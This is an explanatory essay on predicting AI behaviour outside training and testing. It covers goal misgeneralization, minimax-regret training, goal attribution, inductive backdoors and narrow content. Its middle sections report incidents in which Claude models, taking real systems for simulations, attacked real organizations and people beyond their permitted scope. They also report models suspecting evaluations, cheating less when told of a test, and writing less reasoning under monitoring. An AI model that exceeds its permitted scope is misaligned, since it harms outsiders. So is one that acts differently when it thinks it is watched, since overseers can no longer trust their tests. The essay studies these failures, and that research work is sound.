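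The result is about what could happen, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on three games with different values of α. In the corner game, ordinary training produced mice that ignored the cheese unless about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the two goals. The share was about the same in a game where the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. But when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough to make the mouse pursue the cheese itself. In CoinRun, it had taken at most 2 percent. The number of training levels that distinguish two goals therefore doesn't reliably predict, on its own, which goal the agent will pursue.

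### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and rare levels hardly affect an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore recommend training against the worst case. They define an agent's *regret* in a level as the difference between the best possible score there and its own:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those. If the corner-seeking mouse scores 0.1 in a level where 0.9 was possible, its regret is 0.8, and the adversary will return to levels of this kind until the mouse improves. A situation that was rare in the original training set then becomes common.

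The proof is short. In the basic version, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and therefore has no regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is thus zero. If training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent's average regret is at most ε over any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture it meets in use.

Developers don't need to know what the proxy is, which is a great advantage because the goal in CoinRun was so hard to name. But they must be able to create the distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The guarantee also covers only the levels the adversary can choose. If none of them contains a yellow toy that looks like cheese, the proof doesn't cover what the mouse will do with one.

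Real adversaries have to search for high-regret levels and usually have to estimate the regret. One method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested saves the highest-regret levels it finds and replays them, and another also makes small changes to the saved levels. With 1 percent distinguishing levels in the corner game, all the regret-based methods trained the mouse to go to the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The strongest combination edited levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

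Such programs exist only for simple games. The more realistic estimate takes the highest score the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. In the game with keys and chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. The agent was so unlikely to score highly by chance in the distinguishing levels that the method underestimated the highest score possible there. When the training set contained no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its edits could create some.

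### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

In the experiments discussed so far, researchers specified in advance which goal to label "the true goal" and which "the proxy goal". Outside such experiments, an observer has to decide which goal to attribute. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

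Some of their objections are to behavioral measures, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behavior. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can't do better than one that wanders, so its behavior gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese. The same is true if everything in the maze leads to the same result. A mouse may also be unable to reach something it wants, and a measure based only on success wouldn't distinguish this inability from the lack of a goal.

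A deeper objection is that behavior may not show how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want the cheese now or be content to have it later. Any description of the goal can be given one more condition, and both versions may fit everything the mouse has done. Rajcic and Søgaard think definitions precise enough to exclude the alternatives would be impractical outside toy examples.

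Other objections apply to methods that look for goals inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. On their externalist view, the mouse can still be directed toward cheese because the environment partly defines a goal. But if someone puts a yellow ball in the maze, "it is looking for something yellow" will probably predict the mouse's behavior better, even if "it is looking for cheese" better describes what the search is for.

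Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and fitted classifiers to the networks' weights to tell which task each network had learned. The classifiers performed at chance. They think this happened because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, though they admit that their choice of classifier may explain the result. This is weak evidence against looking inside a system, because an observer can also study the activations a network produces while it pursues a goal.

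*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model agent that had to find its way to a target on a grid. The model's activations contained a rough map of where the agent and the target were, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. If such an agent heads for the wrong square, the map could help an observer decide whether it has the wrong goal or has misjudged where the target is.

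### Scoring a goal by its forecasts

One reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that an attribution can be tested like any other forecast. An observer watches an agent in some environments, attributes a goal, and uses it to predict what the agent will do in others. Brown and Young (2026) did this on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, and 96 had one goal followed by another. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that had never been part of a goal in training.

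Instead of naming one goal for each agent, they gave every object a score v. The model's probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)))

If two objects have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the agent chooses the first is about 73 percent. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores could have predicted poorly, because training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they were never trained to find.

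They also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. In their model, training on one object also raises the value of others that resemble it, and some features count for more than others. Suppose that, in the model's measure of similarity, a shared shape counts for 4 and a shared color for 1. If training on a red cross gives that object a value of 5, a blue cross will have a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4 and a red ring a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. An agent that picks one of these two should pick the blue cross about 95 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the model's allowance for confusion between features.)

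The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in the extended experiment. A version fitted only to agents with one training goal predicted the preferences of agents with two. It also did better than a version that used only the most recent goal, because preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

Shape generally mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in theirs. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. An observer who applied the fitted numbers from one maze game to the other might therefore have predicted wrongly. Brown and Young used one type of network and one type of maze, and they decided in advance which features to include.

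Their results do answer part of the objection. Once people agree on a set of test environments and on what counts as choosing an object, they can compare goal attributions objectively by counting correct forecasts. But someone still has to choose the environments, and two descriptions of a goal will tie if no test distinguishes them. For a forecaster, a tie matters only when the agent enters an environment where the two descriptions predict different behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such forecast counts as practical tools, provided researchers are clear about the assumptions behind them.

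### Language models that learned from ambiguous examples

In an early test of a similar kind on a language model, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten conversations in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. The examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something before answering". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?"

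In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the subjects it mentioned. The researchers selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the others 2 or less. A model could therefore do well partly by looking for the ambiance tag. The researchers reversed this link in the test reviews. Averaged over at least ten training runs, models trained on the selected reviews were less accurate on the test than models trained on reviews without the link.

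*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a stricter version of this design. Its 4,038 training examples are all either positive reviews that mention ambiance or negative reviews that don't. The 4,279 test cases have the opposite combinations, so a model that relies on the word "ambiance" will get them wrong. The paper reports that models learn to treat the word as a sign of a positive review.

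Wichers and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma 2B, on arithmetic problems where the user proposed a solution. The user was always right, and the model learned to agree and then work through the problem. Both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" fit these examples. When the researchers tested the model with users who were wrong, they found that the training had made it sycophantic.

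Changing the training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behavior often prevented this. For example, researchers told the model to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, kept the same target ratings, and left the instruction out during testing. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading link between ambiance and ratings. One explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the habit, so training no longer pushed the model to learn it as a general rule.

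Wichers and colleagues could partly predict which instructions would work. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behavior before training, the better it usually worked at preventing that behavior. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and 0.57 for the arithmetic problems. An instruction's meaning was a less reliable guide. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

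A model may also learn something much broader than its examples suggest. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes a summary of an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. On subjects unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Most observers would probably have described the training as "use old bird names" and not expected this. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, the paper reporting the experiment, says that such behavior can be hard to predict from the training set alone.

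In other cases, no single goal may describe a model well. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* treats a language model as a mixture of policies, each responding to particular cues. The researchers first trained a model to approximate such a mixture, then used reinforcement learning, which selected the policies that earned the most reward on the training distribution. Further reinforcement learning may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. An observer who sees only the training behavior could then attribute a goal that is right for those conditions but wrong where the cues differ, such as when they lead the model to treat a real situation as a test.

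## Does behavior in a test predict behavior in the real world?

Before deploying an agent, developers usually test a copy of it in a simulation of the setting where it will work, perhaps with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The test copy and the deployed copy have the same weights, so how well one's behavior predicts the other's depends on the inputs each receives.

### Same inputs, different effects

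Suppose a firm has an agent that pays invoices. In the test, the agent reads a builder's invoice and sends the instruction "pay 400 dollars", and a dummy program replies "accepted". In the office, a second copy reads an identical invoice, and the reply comes from a bank. If we leave randomness aside, each output is

o_t = F(W, i₁, …, i_t)

where W stands for the weights, i₁ to i_t for everything the copy has received so far, and F for the computation. Identical first inputs lead to identical first outputs. If the replies to those outputs also match, so do the second outputs, and so on to the end.

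The test therefore predicts every output of the office copy, although only the office copy pays anyone. On an externalist view, the copies also differ in that "the builder" refers to a real person only in the office. The screening-off formula implies that this difference doesn't affect the outputs. To predict the effects of those outputs, however, the firm needs to know that "the builder" refers to a real person in the office and that the office copy's instructions go to a bank.

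Suppose the dummy program replies in a tenth of a second and the bank takes three seconds. If the agent can detect the delay, its inputs in the test and the office come from different distributions, and the guarantee no longer holds after the first reply. The copies may well still act alike, since most differences don't matter to most decisions. But an agent that behaves well only when replies are fast would pass every such test and then misbehave in the office, much as the CoinRun agents did well until the coin moved.

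A perfect imitation is very hard to keep up over a long task. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the imitation, a run of 100 actions has a 90 percent chance of containing no such clue. For a run of 1,881 actions, the length of one described below, the chance is about 15 percent.

### Where does the system end?

What counts as an internal duplicate is less clear for an AI system than for Oscar, whose twin philosophers could simply describe as a copy of his body. A language model works from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, and it may also have saved notes, tools and databases. Two copies with the same weights may treat the builder's next invoice differently if only one has a note that the builder once sent a false one.

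| What counts as the system | What duplicates must share | What counts as input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same version of the model | All text, notes, tool replies and records |
| Weights and context window | Also the same text so far | New messages, retrieved notes, tool replies and records |
| Weights, context window and saved notes | Also the same notes | New messages, tool replies and records |
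| All of these, with tools and databases | Also the same tools and records | Whatever reaches the whole from outside |

On the last definition, the two invoice agents aren't duplicates, because one includes a dummy payment program and the other a real one, but their outputs still match. A forecaster can draw the system's boundary anywhere, as long as everything that can affect the outputs counts as either internal state or input. Forecasters go wrong when they call two systems "the same model" because their weights match, and then ignore whatever else can affect the outputs.

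### Matching probabilities

Because language models usually generate text partly at random, copies with the same inputs share only the probability of each output. One test run is then like a single roll of a die, and a rare action may not appear even in many runs. If an agent does something harmful in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent test runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model behaves harmfully in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 test runs will include no harmful behavior. If the inputs in real-world use are just like those in the test, the model will behave harmfully in about 100 of 10,000 real-world runs.

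### The simulations that were real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents from Anthropic's own security testing. Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data in an exercise about a fictional company. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They took harmful actions against real organizations' systems.

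Anthropic at first blamed operational failures, partly because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. It later judged that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the surroundings were real. For the most serious incident, researchers showed each reply that Claude Mythos 5 had received, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79 percent of the replies to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1 percent that way. It had treated 72 percent as part of a simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

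The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers asked the separate instances directly, while the original was working on a task. Still, the weights and the replies were the same, so the difference must have come from the rest of the context. Someone who had tested the model only on isolated replies would have expected it to recognize the real internet.

The model's memory also mattered. When a run outgrows the context window, software replaces the earlier text with a summary. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this in as many as 88 percent of its answers. The figure was near zero after the first summary and rose to about 40 percent after the second.

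Another experiment added a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 percent of the time when three turns of its own activity followed it.

### "It takes this for a simulation"

An observer could have said that the AI in these runs took its situation for a simulation, or that it was acting on a real system. The first description is narrow because it would be equally true of a duplicate in a real simulation, while the second is broad because it would be false of that duplicate.

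The broad description predicts effects, such as damage to real organizations. It also helps predict what inputs the model will receive later. For example, the operators of one public service took less than an hour to remove what Mythos 5 had uploaded, whereas a simulated service might have left it there. But the broad description doesn't predict the model's next action well, because that depends on what the model has already received.

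The narrow description should predict behavior better. It implies that the model will continue as long as it believes it is in a simulation, and suggests that it might stop if convinced otherwise. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from chosen points.

| Model | What researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | An opening to its reasoning that called the situation real | Backed off in 100% of reruns, against 5.5% without the edit |
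| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real internet | At one point, said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, against 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | Always dropped its original plan, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated way to carry it out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Acted on the target in 67% of reruns, against 69% |
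| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | Acted on the target in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading |

The description "it takes this for a simulation" worked well for the internal research model, but for Mythos 5 it was useful only when the correction was impossible to miss. It didn't fit Opus 4.7, which had already recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. "It thinks it has permission" would have predicted Opus 4.7's behavior much better.

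The research model's original run also shows that a single sample can make a model look more cautious than it is. The model recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether successive decisions to continue are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have about a 68 percent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop.

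### What a model says and what it does

Observers relied mostly on the models' own words to infer that the models believed they were in a simulation. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that a system that outputs "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can set aside what the words mean and check whether they correlate with the behavior.

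Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a check after a separate incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that served as the model's memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The more edits they made, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task in a simulated environment, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.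 When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A question about a task is a different input from the task itself, so the guarantee for duplicate inputs doesn't cover inferences from one to the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have access to the details of that training.

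### Testing for mistakes about simulations

After its incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake.

In these tests, the model was right that it was in a simulation. A model that attacks because it has correctly spotted a simulation might leave a real system alone, so the test could overestimate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also attacked while calling the real internet a simulation, so a tester can't dismiss the result. Anthropic adds that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior, and that nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in ordinary use.

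Training may have encouraged the mistake. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward concluding that a situation is simulated when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. That guess would be correct in those environments but wrong on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of samples, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Those two models may still behave differently in other settings, because they had different reasons for not going ahead. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse in a setting with fewer obstacles.

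The good results of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of samples, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

### When the model suspects a test

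*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The best-known figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, also mentions OpenAI tests in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

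The 96 percent doesn't mean that the model concluded it was in a test that often, or that it would have acted differently if it hadn't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could suspect a test every time without its results being any less reliable.

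Without evidence of invariance, however, the figure greatly reduces what a clean record can establish. Suppose 1,000 independent runs of such a test produced no harmful action. If the true rate of harm were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 runs would be only about 5 percent. But only about 40 of those runs would be ones in which the model raised no suspicion of a test. In such runs, the rate of harm could be 7 percent and there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in all 40.

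How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested in real use, which AISI's figure doesn't measure. If it suspects this just as often there, the other 960 runs are still relevant.

Researchers have to measure a model's awareness of a test and the effect of that awareness on its behavior separately. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these results come from a single, rather artificial environment. They also measure the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model's own suspicion.

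Forecasting behavior in ordinary use would require the opposite comparison, with test runs that raise no suspicion of a test at all. Realistic surroundings may not be enough to prevent that suspicion, since Mythos 5 mistook most of what it received from the real internet for a simulation.

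## Do descriptions that leave out the environment predict better?

Narrow descriptions, which leave out a system's surroundings, seem well suited to predicting behavior in new surroundings, because moving the system doesn't by itself make them false. Philosophers have proposed several such descriptions, mainly to capture what Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth have in common. For one of Anthropic's models, the narrow description "it takes this for a simulation" was a good predictor of what the model would do next.

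### A function from environments to contents

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor treated narrow content as a function that takes a thinker's context and gives a broad content. For the thought that Oscar and his twin both express with the word "water", the function gives H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. The context includes where the thinker acquired the thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if Oscar were suddenly moved to Twin Earth, he would still be thinking about H2O, at least at first, and would probably mistake XYZ for it.

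The networks trained on identical pictures of apples and wax apples share a narrow content of this kind. The function gives "apple" for a history of training on apples and "wax apple" for a history of training on wax apples, and it would presumably give "plaster apple" if the same pictures had been of plaster apples. Someone who knew the function could work out which outputs would be mistakes for a network with any of these histories, but couldn't use it to predict what number the networks will produce for an apple at night.

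Fodor himself noticed that nobody can state such a content in English, because English words have broad contents, and that the content doesn't make a thought true or false until someone supplies a context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal includes no procedure for finding the function, and suggests that the interesting thing may be the algorithm that computes it. A forecaster would certainly want that algorithm.

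Valerie Walker and Stich tried to express narrow contents by putting brackets around ordinary sentences. A state has the content "[water is wet]" if its broad content is that water is wet, or if it is the matching state in a duplicate of someone with that belief. Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, so this notation gives their beliefs the same content. But if someone hands each of them an unlabeled bottle and asks whether it contains water, Oscar may take a sip while the chemist runs a test, a difference their shared content wouldn't predict.

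### Descriptions and scenarios

A simpler way to leave out the environment is to replace a word with a description, as Chalmers did when he suggested "the clear liquid around here" for "water". This lets us predict that Oscar will call the clear, odorless liquid in the local lakes "water", wherever he grows up and whatever the liquid is made of. But the words in the description may have broad contents too. People on another planet might use "liquid" for very fine grains, and if we replace each such word with another description, we may never finish.

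The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. A content is narrower the more the world would have to change before a duplicate of the thinker lacked it. Degrees seem more useful for prediction than an all-or-nothing test. To predict what the barn unit will do, someone only needs a label that holds wherever the farmer might put the camera, even if it wouldn't hold on every possible planet.

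Chalmers also gives a more technical account, in which a thought's narrow content is a set of scenarios. A scenario is a complete way the world might be, and it belongs to the set if someone who accepted that the world is that way ought to accept the thought. If Oscar accepts that XYZ fills the lakes around him, he should still conclude that the lakes contain water. The account predicts what a good reasoner would conclude from a full description of a new environment. It is harder to apply to the barn unit, which receives pixels and doesn't reason from descriptions.

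Dennett proposed in 1982 that we can describe the world from a subject's point of view by finding the environments to which the subject is ideally suited. For the farm network, those might be places where every large animal of one even tone is a horse. This description is compact and informative. But Robert Stalnaker and others object that someone who believes a murderer is after him would do better in a world without the murderer, so the method can attribute the wrong content. The method also doesn't help much with prediction, because we would have to know how the network behaves in many environments before we could tell which ones suit it.

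Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in their 2018 book *Narrow Content* that no version of narrow content is likely to be useful to theorists. They think a useful content should at least settle whether a thought is true in the circumstances in which it occurs. In one example, Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only Varnsen is right. A shared content can settle this only if its truth is relative to a thinker, and other cases require it to be relative to a time as well. They argue that further examples require its truth to be relative to more and stranger things. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants narrow content to determine truth, but it matters less for prediction, since both men will give the same answer if a caller asks for their room number.

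### Roles and symbols

In 1986, Ned Block proposed identifying a state's narrow content with its *conceptual role*, its causal role in reasoning and decisions. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol, \*. When the thinker believes P and believes Q, they tend to form the belief P\*Q, and from P\*Q they tend to infer both P and Q. We can reasonably interpret \* as "and". Someone who knows this role can predict that a thinker who comes to believe P\*Q will probably come to believe P, whether the beliefs are about H2O or XYZ.

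The proposal works less well for "horse", which has no such clear set of inferences. Block also recognized that the proposal leads to *holism*. If nearly all of a state's connections belong to its role, then learning one new fact may slightly change the role of everything else. Roles don't change this way in a network with fixed weights, but one unit's role still depends on many others. A full account of the barn unit's role might be nearly as long as a description of the whole network, and an observer with that description wouldn't need the role to predict the network's behavior.

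Stich went further in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. According to Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), he argued that the way we attribute content varies with context, whereas computational psychology describes processes by their form alone. He concluded that a mature cognitive science would do without content. On this *syntactic* view, we would describe the barn unit by its place in the network, its weights and the rules by which its number affects other numbers, and that description would still be true at night.

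The farmer knows that a cow will walk past, but not which pixel values the camera will send. A syntactic description doesn't connect the two, so someone must first work out how cows at night affect the camera's output. A symbol's form is also uninformative without the rules of the system it belongs to. Block and Stalnaker make the related point that the mental sentence Oscar uses for "water is wet" could, in another mental language, mean that dogs have fur. Egan agrees with Stich that computation is formal, but she thinks content is useful because it varies with context. Theorists can use it to describe what a process achieves in the environment they care about.

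### Egan's mathematical functions

Egan's own candidate is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. In Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, one example comes from a theory by Shadmehr and Wise of how people reach for objects. The brain first works out where the hand is, using signals from the muscles and joints. It then subtracts that position from the position of the target:

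X_target − X_hand = X_difference

Finally, it converts the difference into changes in the joint angles. The middle step is ordinary vector subtraction. A sailor who knows the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port could use it to set a course for the treasure.

Suppose the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 20), in centimeters, so the function gives a difference of (20, 15). The person then puts on glasses that make everything look 5 centimeters further to the right, and reaches without seeing the hand. The mechanism now receives (35, 20) for the cup and computes (25, 15), so the hand will land 5 centimeters to the right of the cup, at least on the first attempt. The description "It represents where the cup is" would have led us to expect a successful reach. The function gives a better prediction, but we still needed to know a fact about the surroundings,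 which is how the glasses shift the image.

Egan says that knowing the function a mechanism computes lets a theorist predict what it will do in any environment, including those where it fails at its usual task. To explain why the mechanism normally succeeds, the theorist also needs facts about its normal environment. For example, in David Marr's theory of vision, an early filter smooths the image and computes how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. The filter would compute the same function anywhere, but it helps an animal see only in environments where sharp changes in brightness tend to mark real boundaries.

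Everyday content can vary even when a component's behavior doesn't. Egan adapts an example in which part of one creature's visual system is physically identical to part of another's auditory system. Theorists would say the first part computes depth and the second computes properties of sound. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would behave differently.

Egan also imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. Its duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. In Egan's story, the textbook sells badly because readers need an appendix to relate it to questions about their own planet. "Edgedow" is still a broad content, because the mechanism might track something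 else on a third planet. Like "horse, or cow at night", it covers an extra environment by adding to the label.

Egan argues that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer classifications that depend less on context, because generalizations based on them cover more cases. This seems right, but it doesn't show how to find a description that is both short and accurate. Specifying the exact function that a large network computes takes billions of weights. A short description such as "it adds the two numbers" is a hypothesis that researchers have checked on some inputs. A network may add three-digit numbers correctly but fail on ten-digit ones, in which case the description was never entirely true, even in the network's original environment. So a forecaster also needs evidence that the network still computes the function on unfamiliar inputs.

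### Finding a variable inside a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for this kind of evidence in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, they asked the model whether an item's price lay between two amounts, such as 5 and 10 dollars. Earlier research had suggested that language models solve this with two checks:

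- L: is the price above the lower amount?
- U: is the price below the upper amount?

The answer is "yes" if both are true. This two-step description is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a variable in the description has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

An *interchange intervention* tests the correspondence by moving part of the activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose the range is 5 to 10 dollars in both runs:

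| | Price | L | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | $3 | False | True | No |
| Source run | $12 | True | False | No |
| Base run with L from the source run | $3 | True | True | Yes |

The model answers "no" in both ordinary runs. If the transplanted activations carry L, the combined run should produce "yes". Transplanting an unrelated part of the activations, or a part that carried only the final answer, probably wouldn't have this effect.

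The part that carries L need not be a single neuron. Let r_base and r_source be the activations at the same place in the two runs, and let the rows of a matrix Q be the directions thought to carry the variable. The new activations are

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The first term keeps everything outside the chosen directions from the base run, and the second takes the chosen directions from the source run. If there were only two activations and the first carried L, combining (2, 7) from the base run with (−3, 4) from the source run would give (−3, 7). Huang and colleagues used a search method that adjusts Q until the combined runs give the answers that the two-check description predicts. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. They located L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the price.

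### Checking whether the model still computes it

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar signs with another currency symbol. They judged whether an answer was correct using *counterfactual simulation*, which checks whether the model has computed the same variables as before.

Suppose Llama answers "yes" when someone asks whether an item priced at £7 costs between £5 and £10. If it used the two checks, L must have been true. A researcher takes the activations that should carry L and transplants them into ten dollar prompts that the model answered correctly, all with prices below the upper amount. Each should now produce "yes". If nine do, the score for this check is 0.9. If only four do, the model probably didn't compute L in the usual way, and its answer about the pounds is suspect. In general, for k earlier prompts,

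score = (1/k) Σ [answer after the transplant = answer the description predicts]

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Averaging over several prompts reduces the influence of anything peculiar to one of them. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when a model seldom makes mistakes, but it requires k extra runs for each answer.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks. One was the price task. In the others, the model had to find the name that occurs only once in a short story, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books. They altered each task in two ways, for a total of ten shifted settings. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The comparison methods included the model's confidence in its own output and a probe on the last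 token of the prompt, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Counterfactual simulation had the best AUROC in eight of the ten settings and averaged 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods. The table shows some of the results, with the best of several confidence measures in each row.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
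|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the story | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City question in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Misleading extra option in a multiple-choice question | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer passage from Harry Potter | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The advantage was greatest where researchers understood the task well. The multiple-choice questions ranged from abstract algebra to international law, and the only variable they could locate for all of the questions was the position of the chosen option. On familiar multiple-choice prompts, confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). Another method, which needs less computation and measures how clearly a variable takes one of its usual values, was often weak, scoring only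 0.611 on the stories with Chinese names.

One result suggests that counterfactual simulation still works well when the model is less accurate. Each prompt in the city task begins with solved examples, which the researchers took from a single country, varying which one. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy was 89 percent, one confidence measure scored 0.933, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the confidence score to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

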